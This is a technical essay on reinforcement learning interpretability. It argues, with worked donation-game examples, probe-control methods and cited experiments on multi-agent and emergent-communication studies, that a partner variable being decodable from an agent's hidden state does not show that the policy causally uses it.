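# Decodable and causally used: testing whether reinforcement learning agents act on what probes find about their partners

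## What separates information a policy carries from information it acts on?

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions that brought more reward more likely. When several agents share an environment, facts about the others matter to each agent, such as their goals, their abilities and whether they have helped so far. Researchers can often recover such facts from a trained agent's internal activations with a linear probe, which is a simple statistical model. Recovering a fact this way does not show that the agent acts on it, so that claim needs a different experiment.

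An agent's policy is the trained function that turns what it has observed into probabilities of its next actions. The latest observation often doesn't contain enough information to choose well, so designers give the policy a memory. In a recurrent network this memory is the hidden state, a vector of activations that the network updates at every step and uses to compute its action. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, write the update as h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), where o(t) is the observation at step t, and the policy as π(a(t) | h(t)), the probability of action a(t) given the hidden state. Earlier events can influence the action only through h(t), but h(t) may also hold traces of events that have no influence on the action.

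Many training algorithms divide the learner into an actor, which is the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used only to guide training. The two often share a hidden state, so a variable that appears there may have been learned for either of them.

### The donation game

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. The donation game is among the simplest. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to give or refuse. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. In any single round, a player is therefore 1 better off refusing, whatever the partner does, but each player gains 2 if both give and nothing if both refuse.

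Repetition changes the incentives, provided that what a player does now affects what the partner does later. Reciprocity creates that link: it means giving more to a partner because that partner gave more, and less because it gave less. An agent needs some record of the partner's conduct for this, and a running average will do. Let x(t) be 1 if the partner gave in round t and 0 if it refused. The contribution trace is

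m(t) = 0.5 m(t−1) + 0.5 x(t), with m(0) = 0.

The latest round has a weight of 0.5, and each earlier round has half the weight of the one after it. A partner that gives twice and then refuses produces traces of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The trace is a social variable, a quantity about another agent.

### Decodable

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit after they have frozen the agent, so that the agent no longer learns. For the contribution trace it has the form

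m̂(t) = w · h(t) + b,

where m̂(t) is the probe's estimate, and the weights w and the constant b are whatever values make the estimate most accurate on a set of recorded rounds. The researchers then turn to rounds that they kept out of the fitting and compute the average squared error, E, between m̂(t) and m(t). The trace is decodable if E is well below the error of suitable baselines, such as a probe that Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted to random vectors in place of hidden states.

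This is a statistical relation between h and m. For a fixed set of recorded rounds, it does not depend on π. Replacing the part of the network that turns h into action probabilities with a constant would leave E unchanged. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accordingly accept probe accuracy as evidence that a property is present in the activations, but not that the model depends on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, offer an analogy. Someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, and a sufficiently good instrument can recover the word from the ripples, although the pond does nothing with that information.

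### Causally used

The second definition rests on what philosophers call the interventionist account of causation. As Millière and Buckner state it, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. To apply this to a policy, split the hidden state into a part u that represents the social variable and a remainder v. Then overwrite u with another value u′, leave v alone, and run the rest of the network:

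Δ = π(give | u′, v) − π(give | u, v).

The variable is causally used if Δ differs from zero for some u, u′ and v. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines causal dependence the same way in its appendix, requiring two values of X to yield different values of Y under at least one setting of everything else.

The "at least one setting" requirement is weak, because a policy would meet it by responding to its partner's record in a single configuration that never arises in play. Experimenters therefore have reason to report the size of Δ and to draw u, u′ and v from values that the network reaches when it runs normally. Separating u from v also takes work, because a trained network seldom stores the variable in one unit. More often the variable lies along a direction that spans many units, and the experimenter has to find that direction before overwriting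 anything.

It also matters that Δ measures action probabilities rather than reward, because erasing information an agent acts on can raise its reward. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines use through performance, so removing information a model uses should make it worse at its task. That definition suits a network whose task is to give correct answers, but it can mislead in a social dilemma. Suppose an agent gives with probability 0.88 to a partner with a spotless record and 0.12 to a partner with no record of giving, and its current partner gives every round regardless. If the partner's record is erased, the agent makes about 0.76 fewer gifts per round while the partner keeps giving. The agent's reward rises even though it had been acting on the erased information.

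### Three agents with the same memory

Suppose three agents play the repeated donation game, each with a single number as its hidden state. The number starts at 0 for all three. In each round, an agent chooses its action based on its number at the end of the previous round.

The ignorer stores m and gives with probability 0.05 whatever m is.

The reciprocator stores m and gives with probability sigmoid(4m − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

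The payoff tracker keeps a trace of the benefits it has received, rather than of its partner's actions. It divides each benefit by 3, updates the trace with the same rule, and feeds the trace into the reciprocator's formula. In ordinary play, the tracker receives a benefit of 3 exactly when its partner gives, so the trace equals m in every round.

| Partner's history | Number in memory | Ignorer gives | Reciprocator gives | Payoff tracker gives |
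|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounds yet | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gave | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gave, gave | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gave, gave, refused | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

A probe with w = 1 and b = 0 returns m exactly for all three agents, so E is zero on every round, including held-out ones. No refinement of the probe could distinguish the agents, because their hidden states are identical in ordinary play.

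An intervention does separate the ignorer from the other two. If we overwrite the 0.375 in memory with 0.75 after the history "gave, gave, refused", the ignorer's probability of giving stays at 0.05, so Δ = 0. The reciprocator's rises from 0.38 to 0.73, so Δ is about 0.35. The partner's record is decodable from the ignorer's memory, but the ignorer doesn't act on it, while the reciprocator does.

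The payoff tracker also shows a Δ of about 0.35, and its stored number clearly drives its giving. But that number records income, which matches the partner's generosity as long as every gift arrives and the agent has no other income. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can establish that a component matters to behaviour and still fit several accounts of what the component does. Telling the payoff tracker from the reciprocator requires changing the environment so that gifts and income differ.

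A few hundred rounds of play would show that the ignorer's giving never varies with its partner's, so in this toy case nobody needs to examine its internals. Trained agents are harder to judge from play alone. Two agents may both give early in an episode and stop towards the end because each has learned when giving pays. Each agent's giving will then correlate with the other's record, although neither responds to it.

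### A network with idle parts

The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* makes the same point with a worked example that involves no game or learning. Geiger and colleagues built a network with three internal units that adds three digits, i, j and k. Input weights of (1, 1, 0) make the first unit equal to i + j, weights of (1, 1, 1) make the second equal to i + j + k, and weights of (0, 0, 1) make the third equal to k. The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output copies the second unit.

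Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third by copying the values they hold. Replacing the first unit's value with 9, its value for the digits 4, 5 and 6, leaves the output at 6. Replacing the second unit's value with 15, its value for those same digits, changes the output to 15. No value written into the first or third unit affects the output.

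Raising i by 1 still raises the output by 1, through the second unit. The output therefore depends on i + j, but not on the unit that encodes i + j. "Causally used" is a claim about a particular representation, so it can be false even when behaviour depends on the variable. Similarly, an agent could keep a perfect copy of its partner's record in one part of its hidden state that doesn't affect its actions, while responding to the partner through another part.

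Designers can deliberately build parts that carry information a network doesn't use, but training also seems to produce them. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using probes, they could decode the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly all of the locations they examined. But when they swapped activations between inputs, they found that only a few of those locations held the relation in a form that affected the model's verdict. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among the features that probes give weight to. The same pattern seems to occur in brains. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which an object's category is decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

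A network can also act on information that probes mostly miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, on counting objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions (replacing them with activations from a different run) flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the prediction. Probe accuracy, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether the network uses the probed activations.

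Philosophers of mind have a related standard for when an internal state represents something. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three criteria that Harding set out earlier: the state bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Decodability is evidence for the first criterion only. The overwritten reciprocator meets all three. Its memory holds 0.75 when the partner's true trace is 0.375, and it gives more readily than the partner's record warrants. The ignorer's memory can be just as wrong without affecting what it does.

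### Claims that agents have learned reciprocity

Reciprocity means acting a certain way because of what a partner did, and a probe cannot establish that causal link. An agent whose hidden state tracks its partner's contributions to three decimal places may be a reciprocator, or it may be an ignorer, whose actions don't depend on those contributions. Reporting that the agent "represents its partner's cooperativeness" therefore doesn't distinguish between the two.

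Research on cooperative agents shows how easily information a policy carries can be mistaken for information it acts on. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) describes agents that had to cover landmarks together. A linear readout of an agent's hidden state predicted which landmark each of the other agents would end up on, while a linear readout of its raw observations did not. The paper concludes that the agents learn models containing explicit information about the intentions of others. That conclusion is well supported as a claim about what information the agents carry, but a readout cannot show whether an agent used that information to choose its own landmark.

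Mon-Williams and colleagues trained recurrent agents to play a cooking game with partners who differed in their speed at two subtasks, and let each agent decide which subtask its partner worked on. Probes recovered the partner's speeds more accurately as an episode went on, and the agents tended to assign partners to the subtask they were faster at. When the partner changed halfway through an episode, both the hidden states and the assignments shifted to match. The researchers therefore describe the agent as using its internal representation of the partner to allocate the work. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and some part of the hidden state must drive the allocation, because the policy has no other input. But the probe results and behaviour don't establish whether it is the same part from which the probes read the partner's speeds.

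In both experiments the agents share a goal, so helping is not a sacrifice. In a social dilemma, a partner loses out when an agent carries information about it but doesn't act on it. Suppose a player's trace in the reciprocator's memory is 0.5, and the player gives once more and then refuses forever. Compared with refusing straight away, the gift lowers the player's own payoff by 1 but raises the reciprocator's later giving by about 0.8 gifts in total, worth about 2.4 to the player. The ignorer would record the same gift just as accurately, but the player would get nothing back for it.

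## What does a successful probe show?

A probe's score means little unless the reader knows which episodes the researchers recorded and what they compared the score with. For example, researchers might test whether an agent trained on the donation game carries its partner's contribution trace, m(t), in its hidden state.

### Running the study

The researchers freeze the agent and record it playing against many partners. The partners should differ from one another, and each should vary its behavior within an episode. A partner that gives every round has a trace of 1 − 0.5^t after t rounds, so a probe could predict the trace from the round number alone. Partners that give at random, at rates that change partway through an episode, avoid this problem. For every round, the researchers store the hidden state h(t) and compute the label m(t) from the log of the partner's actions.

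They then fit the probe. A hidden state often has more than a hundred dimensions, and an unrestricted fit can latch on to accidents of the recording. Ridge regression, a common remedy, penalises large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (w · h(t) + b − m(t))² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers choose λ by checking the fit on some of the training episodes that they hold back, without touching the test data.

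How researchers divide the data matters as much as the fit. If they assign individual rounds at random, round 11 of an episode might go into the training set and round 12 into the test set, with a similar hidden state and trace. The probe could then score well by matching each test round to its neighbours. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, probed agents that had to steer a hidden state machine by choosing some of the symbols that moved it between states, while the environment drew the rest at random. He assigned whole episodes to either the training set (70%) or the test set (30%).

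A social study should also test its probes on partners that weren't used in training. Otherwise a probe may identify a familiar partner by its habits and output that partner's typical trace. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their probes on 16 of the 20 runs with each partner and tested them on the other 4, so their test doesn't show whether the probes would work on a new partner.

For a numerical label such as the trace, a natural score is the share of variance explained, 1 − E/Var(m), which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect probe. For yes-or-no labels, accuracy overstates how good a probe is when one answer is much more common than the other. If partners give 95% of the time, a probe that always guesses "gave" is 95% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, is 50%. Allchin also reports recovery, (accuracy − majority)/(1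 − majority), where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A probe that is 96% accurate when the majority is 95% has a recovery of only 0.2.

### Noise, observations and untrained networks

A probe fitted to random noise vectors can do no better than predict the average. If a probe of the hidden state beats it, that shows only that the hidden state has some relation to the label, however weak. The table gives the scores of three probes that use no trained network. The scores follow from the definition of the trace, for a long game against a partner that gives at random in half of all rounds.

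| Input to the probe | Average squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.083 | 0% |
| Partner's latest action | 0.021 | 75% |
| Two untrained memory units | below 0.0001 | over 99.9% |

The latest action explains so much of the variance because each round contributes in proportion to the square of its weight, and the latest round has the largest weight. A hidden state that held only this action would therefore do well against the noise baseline and could be mistaken for a memory of the partner's record. Comparing it with a probe on the raw observation o(t) would reveal this mistake, because anything that probe recovers is available to an agent with no memory.

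The last row needs more explanation. The simplest recurrent unit follows the rule h(t) = a h(t−1) + x(t), where x(t) is again the partner's action, 1 or 0, and a is a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random when the network is created. Without any training, the unit holds

x(t) + a x(t−1) + a² x(t−2) + …,

which is a fading record of everything the partner has done. Take two such units, with a = 0.4 and a = 0.6, and a probe that puts a weight of 0.25 on each. After the history "gave, gave, refused" the units hold 0.56 and 0.96, so the probe returns 0.38. The true trace is 0.375. Over any history, the estimate is never more than about 0.04 too high, and fitting the constant b removes most of that error.

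Larger networks work in much the same way. A standard recurrent network computes h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U o(t)), where W and U are matrices of weights that start out random. While the activations are small, tanh changes them little, and

h(t) ≈ U o(t) + W U o(t−1) + W² U o(t−2) + ….

Each past observation reaches the hidden state through a different random matrix, and with enough units a linear readout can separate the recent ones. But old observations fade if W shrinks its input, and large activations push tanh towards its extremes, where different histories become hard to tell apart.

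Measurements on untrained networks support this, though the results differ between variables. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed image encoders for facts about 22 video games, such as the score and the positions of objects. They used the F1 score, which penalises both false detections and missed cases. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.14 on average, a randomly initialised encoder scored 0.44, and an encoder trained on the labels scored 0.82. The untrained encoder therefore recovered a good deal from the current image, but the experiment didn't test memory.

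*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) compares the memories of trained agents with those of an untrained network. The agents learned to cross unfamiliar buildings while sensing only their own movements. The researchers led an untrained recurrent network along a trained agent's path, then tried to decode a floor plan from each network's memory. The decoded plans overlapped with the true ones by 12.5% for the untrained network and 32.5% for the trained one. The researchers also gave each memory to a second agent that had to make the same journey. The trained memory made its routes more efficient by 13 percentage points, while the untrained memory helped no more than a blank one.

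An untrained copy of the agent is likely to be a much tougher baseline for the contribution trace than it was for the maps. The trace is a fading sum of recent inputs, which a random recurrent network provides without training, while a map has to be pieced together over many steps and includes parts of the building the agent never touched. For a fair comparison, the copy should have the same architecture as the trained agent and receive the same recorded observations.

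If the probe did equally well on the trained agent and its untrained copy, that would show that training had not made the trace easier to read, but the agent could still be using it. Training might barely change the random recurrent weights and adjust only the layer that turns h into actions, and the agent could still reciprocate well. Training can also make variables harder to read. When Anand and colleagues probed agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the average F1 was 0.27, against 0.38 for an untrained encoder on the same games. They call these results preliminary.

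### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from what the probe itself learns, rather than from what the representation encodes. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's word vectors, then compared their accuracy with that of probes trained on a control task that could be solved only by memorising. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

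| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the word vectors. Using a much smaller hidden layer reliably helped restrain such probes, but dropout, a popular method, did not.

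The equivalent control task for the donation game would assign each partner a random number and fit a probe to predict it in new episodes with the same partners. Success would mean that the probe can identify partners, and that some of its accuracy on the trace may come from memorised associations between partners and their habits. If all the test partners are new, the probe can't have memorised anything about them, and the control task becomes impossible.

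Selectivity also depends on the representation, which complicates its use as a measure of the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy on the first layer of their language model than on the second, but higher selectivity on the second. They suggest that the first layer may make each word's identity easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model with prompts. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison by that measure, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

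Shuffled labels are a simpler control, but the way researchers shuffle them matters. In a social dilemma, giving may decline as the last round approaches, so the trace moves with the round number. Shuffling the labels of all rounds together would destroy this pattern too, making the control no stronger than random noise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves each sequence's whole run of labels to a different sequence, which preserves any drift over time. On a bracket-matching task, control probes scored about 24%, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

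*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers created controls by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes outperformed these controls. A study of the donation game could likewise shuffle traces only among hidden states from the same round.

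### What the hidden state adds

Subtracting a baseline's score from the hidden state's score can mislead when the two hold different information. For example, a hidden state might hold only m(t−1), the trace up to the previous round. Against the random partner, it explains 25% of the variance in m(t), while the baseline, the partner's latest action, explains 75%. Subtraction gives −50 percentage points, which makes the hidden state look useless, although the two together determine m(t) exactly.

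Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by fitting one probe to the baseline B and the hidden state together, and another to the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state:

gain = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0]).

In the example, the memory contributes a gain of 25 points (100% − 75%). In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not already in the input word vectors lasted much deeper into the network.

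For a social agent, B can include the latest observation, the round number, a trace of the agent's own actions and the hidden state of an untrained copy. The gain then measures what the trained hidden state adds beyond all of these combined.

A probe measures how accessible information is to a linear readout, so a successful one shows that the network has kept the relevant part of its observation history in a convenient form. The agent has seen everything its partner did, so the full history already determines m(t), and no hidden state can contain more information about m(t) than that history does. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish the amount of information from its accessibility using the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain text but is much less useful to someone without the key.

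### False alarms in social settings

When partners have different but fixed habits, a probe can score well by separating generous partners from stingy ones and predicting each group's average, without tracking what any partner does from round to round. Testing on held-out partners does not prevent this, because a new generous partner resembles the old ones. Researchers can check for it by subtracting each partner's average trace from both the labels and the predictions, then scoring what remains.

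A probe can also appear to find a memory of the partner when the agent remembers only its own actions. A tit-for-tat partner gives in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. Apart from the first gift, the partner's trace is therefore the agent's own record of giving, delayed by one round. A hidden state that recorded only the agent's own actions would let a probe recover the partner's trace almost perfectly.

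Allchin addresses a related problem, that an agent's play keeps the environment in a few familiar states, by fitting a separate probe to episodes of random play. Random play alone would not help with tit-for-tat, which copies random actions just as it copies deliberate ones. Partners that follow a script whatever the agent does would break the link between the agent's actions and theirs, and B should include a trace of the agent's own actions.

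Self-play creates a harder problem because one network often controls every player. If two copies of a deterministic policy receive equivalent observations, they act alike in every round, so each player's record of giving is identical to its partner's. A probe that finds such a record can't show whether it is the player's own or its partner's.

This confusion can arise even when the copies act differently. Suppose that two agents have to cover two landmarks, and their shared network has learned that whoever starts on the left takes the left landmark. A probe on the right-hand agent's hidden state can predict the partner's goal from the agent's own starting position, because the same weights produce both agents' behavior. The decoded "partner goal" then reflects what the network has learned about how its copies behave, and the agent may have observed nothing about this particular partner.

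An agent's knowledge of its own habits can be a sensible basis for predicting a partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses the learner's own policy to infer other agents' goals. But this knowledge becomes misleading when the partner has different habits. Researchers can test whether a probe relies on it by fitting the probe in self-play, then pairing the frozen agent with scripted or separately trained partners that break the self-play convention. If the probe still predicts the landmark that a copy of the agent would have chosen, it was decoding the agent's own habits. Goal probes like those in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* need this check whenever the agents share weights. The objection doesn't apply to Mon-Williams and colleagues' results, because the partners in their experiment ran on separate, fixed networks.

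### When a probe fails

A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. Suppose two units each hold either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and they have the same value if and only if the partner gave in the last round. Their product is then 1 if the partner gave and −1 otherwise. But neither unit correlates with the partner's action, and nor does any weighted sum of them, so the best linear estimate is a constant.

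A probe with a hidden layer could learn the product, so researchers can run one alongside the linear probe, as *Refit the Probe* does. The hidden-layer probe scored a little higher than the linear probe on some networks (0.852 against 0.804 in one case) and lower on others, so the paper's main result did not depend on using a linear probe. However, a more flexible probe may compute the answer itself. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model a researcher proposes. They recommend starting with the simplest probe and treating the result with caution if only a nonlinear one succeeds.

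The Atari results show that a failed probe may be weak evidence about an agent's competence. In Pong, the PPO agent that Anand and colleagues tested averaged 21 points, the highest possible score. Yet probes on its features had an F1 of 0.09, about the same as the 0.10 for an untrained encoder. It is hard to see how the agent could win every point without information about where the ball was. But the probes had to predict the exact value of each variable, and an agent could play well using coarser information, such as whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

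Allchin's study gives better evidence that the information was absent. He first trained the same kind of recurrent network with the correct states as labels, and it learned to identify them perfectly, so the architecture could hold the information. Agents trained with a weak reinforcement learning algorithm earned no more than random play on a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, and probes for the state stayed at chance. Since the behaviour and the probes agreed, it is more plausible that the agents had not learned the state. If behaviour does depend on a partner's earlier actions and the probe finds nothing, the probe has missed something, because those actions can affect a recurrent policy's decision only through h(t).

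### The strongest claim

If a probe of the donation agent passes all these controls, the researchers can claim that a linear probe can read the partner's past contributions from the agent's hidden state, and can do so better than from the latest observation, the round number, the agent's own past actions or an untrained copy of the network. The claim covers new partners of the kind they tested, in the situations the agent encountered. Barez and colleagues would also want the result to hold across random seeds and different splits of the data.

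If a probe does better on the trained agent than on its untrained copy, this also suggests that training made the trace more accessible. The comparison doesn't show whether training the actor or the critic was responsible.

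## Why would a policy carry information about its partner that it does not use?

A network may keep information it has observed about its partner because nothing in training discourages this. Its critic may need information that its actor doesn't. The information may also be correlated with something the policy does use, or the designers may have trained the network to predict the partner.

### Reward does not remove unused memory

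PPO and related algorithms change each weight according to how it affects the probability of the actions the agent took. Take an agent that gives with probability π = sigmoid(c·m + d), where m is the partner's trace in memory and c and d are weights. Let g be 1 if the agent gave and 0 if it refused, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. If θ is a weight that affects how the network computes m, a training step changes θ in proportion to

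A · (g − π) · c · ∂m/∂θ.

When c = 0, as in the ignorer, this is zero regardless of the agent's actions and reward, so training on reward neither improves the memory nor erases it. The same holds in a larger network, provided that the stored value doesn't later feed into activations that affect the action. Even an untrained recurrent network holds a fading record of its recent inputs, so there is some information to keep from the start.

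In practice, c is more likely to be small than exactly zero. With c = −1 and d = −5, the agent gives with probability 0.007 to a partner with a trace of 0 and 0.002 to a partner with a trace of 1. The agent uses the trace by the strict definition, but a difference this small would hardly matter to the partner.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) defines an optimal representation as one that allows the best achievable performance and is as compressed as possible. PPO's objective for the actor promotes only performance. It contains an estimate of how good each action was and a bonus for varying the actions, but no term for what the hidden state contains.

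Other features of training can remove unused information. Weight decay shrinks weights that the reward does not maintain, and a very small memory may not have room for every variable. But the agents Mon-Williams and colleagues trained had 128 memory units, and two numbers were enough to describe a partner's skills.

Designers who want to remove information from a network can penalize the network for encoding it. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a policy network that did not encode how far an episode had progressed. They trained a second network to tell which of two observations came first, using only the policy network's features, and trained those features to make the task impossible. Removing the information made little measurable difference to performance. On a scale where PPO scores 100, the penalty raised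 the average score on new game levels from 162.3 to 163.7, much less than the spread between training runs.

### The critic needs facts that the actor does not

Suppose each partner in the donation game gives with its own fixed probability p, whatever the agent does. Refusing earns the agent 3p per round on average, and giving earns 3p − 1. Refusing is better by 1 against every partner, so the best action never depends on p.

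The agent's future reward does depend on p. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and an agent that always refuses can expect a total of

V = 3p + 0.9(3p) + 0.9²(3p) + … = 3p / (1 − 0.9) = 30p.

A partner with p = 0.2 is worth 6 to the agent, and a partner with p = 0.8 is worth 24.

The agent can't observe p, so an accurate critic has to estimate it from the partner's record. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best estimate after k gifts in t rounds is (k + 1)/(t + 2). Eight gifts in ten rounds imply a value of 22.5, and two gifts imply 7.5. Without the record, a critic could do no better than predict 15 for every partner, which gives an average squared error of 75. Training adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error, so it strongly favors a network that keeps the record. A count of all past gifts would give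 the critic better estimates than the contribution trace, which puts half its weight on the latest round. But the two are correlated, so a probe for the trace would partly succeed.

The actor has no such incentive. It learns from the advantage, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from that state under the current policy. If the agent currently gives with probability q, the advantage is q − 1 for giving and q for refusing. The p has cancelled out, so accurate advantages never favour treating generous and stingy partners differently. The actor benefits from the critic's knowledge of p only indirectly, because better predictions of reward make its own training signal less noisy.

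When the actor and critic share layers, both of their losses shape the same hidden state. The critic's loss then tends to keep information about the partner's giving in that state, where a probe can find it. Overwriting that information would change the critic's prediction but not the action probabilities.

Raileanu and Fergus describe the same asymmetry in the platform game Ninja. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so discounting makes the shorter level worth more. A PPO agent with a shared network gave the shorter level a higher value from the first frame. Nothing in the scene indicated the level's length, so the researchers infer that the agent had learned to recognise individual levels by features such as the background.

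Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on 16 games, either with one network for both actor and critic or with a separate network for each, and estimated how much information each network's features contained. Compared with the shared network, the separate critic held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor held 20% less. We would expect this if the critic needs to identify levels and the actor mostly doesn't.

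The actor with its own network held 37% more information about future reward than the shared network did, although no critic loss had trained its features. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the critic still influenced which actions the actor learned, and the resulting policy reached situations whose observations contained more information about future reward. The actor extracted about the same share of that information as the shared network had. Giving the actor its own network therefore removes one source of unused information, but observations can still supply it.

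Information that the critic puts into a shared layer may also come to affect actions. Raileanu and Fergus argue that shared networks perform poorly on new levels because their policies rely on features that only the critic needed. Their agent with separate networks scored 62% higher than PPO on new levels. In the four games where they tested variants, it also beat two versions that still trained the policy network to predict value. A donation agent whose critic tracks p could likewise learn to treat generous partners differently, even though doing so does not increase its reward. Although the derivation shows that the agent does not need p, finding out whether it uses p requires an intervention.

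### Information that comes with something useful

Suppose an agent shares an orchard with a partner and should pick apples only when there are plenty. Restrained partners leave more apples on the trees, so an agent that remembers how many apples it has seen lately also carries information about its partner's restraint. If the remembered number has a correlation of 0.8 with restraint, a linear probe on it explains 64% of the variance in restraint. But the agent would pick just as readily if the extra apples came from good weather. The payoff tracker, which remembered its income, is similar.

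An experiment on communication shows how such correlations can arise from a network's architecture. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent had a payoff matrix giving its reward for every combination of the two agents' actions. Both agents saw both matrices. One agent sent a symbol with no prior meaning, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. Sending a message carried no penalty, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

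The researchers distinguished two properties:

- **Positive signalling** means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does.
- **Positive listening** means that some message changes the behaviour of the agent receiving it, compared with an all-zero message.

They measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Mutual information is zero when two variables are unrelated and grows as each becomes more predictable from the other. When every round used the same payoffs, the agents learned not to signal, and each usually settled on one action. When the payoffs changed at random every round, speaker consistency rose to 0.19 in the smallest games and 0.54 in the largest, compared with 0.02 or less for random messages. One agent in a pair clearly announced its next move. The messages alone would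 suggest that the agents had learned to communicate.

To measure listening, the researchers introduced the causal influence of communication, or CIC. For each of T test games, they held the receiver's other observations o fixed, overwrote the incoming message with each possible message m in turn, and recorded the receiver's action probabilities π(a | o, m). Weighting each message by the sender's probability of sending it, p(m), gives p(a, m) = π(a | o, m) p(m), and p(a) is the sum of p(a, m) over messages. Then

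CIC = (1/T) Σ Σ Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ],

where the sums run over games, messages and actions. If the message makes no difference, p(a, m) equals p(a) p(m) and every term is zero. If a receiver with two equally likely messages takes an action with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after the other, the measure is 0.37.

The measure must be calculated within each game before averaging. Suppose the sender always truthfully announces its action and the receiver always picks the best response. With random payoffs, the best response to "I will play 1" is action 1 in half of the games and action 2 in the other half. Pooling the games would make the receiver's actions look unrelated to the messages, even though the receiver acts on every message. A study would have the same problem if it averaged a partner's effect on the agent over situations where the partner pushes the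 agent in opposite directions.

The messages had almost no effect. The published CIC values are offset from the formula, so a message with no influence scores the logarithm of the number of messages instead of 0. In the smallest games, the average CIC was 1.408, compared with a minimum of 1.386 for no influence. In the largest games, the average and the minimum were both 2.303. Depending on game size, between 89.3% and 99.9% of test games scored within 2% of that minimum.

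Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents under altered conditions to find out why the messages were informative. The table lists the speaker consistency for each condition.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered in place of real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
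| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

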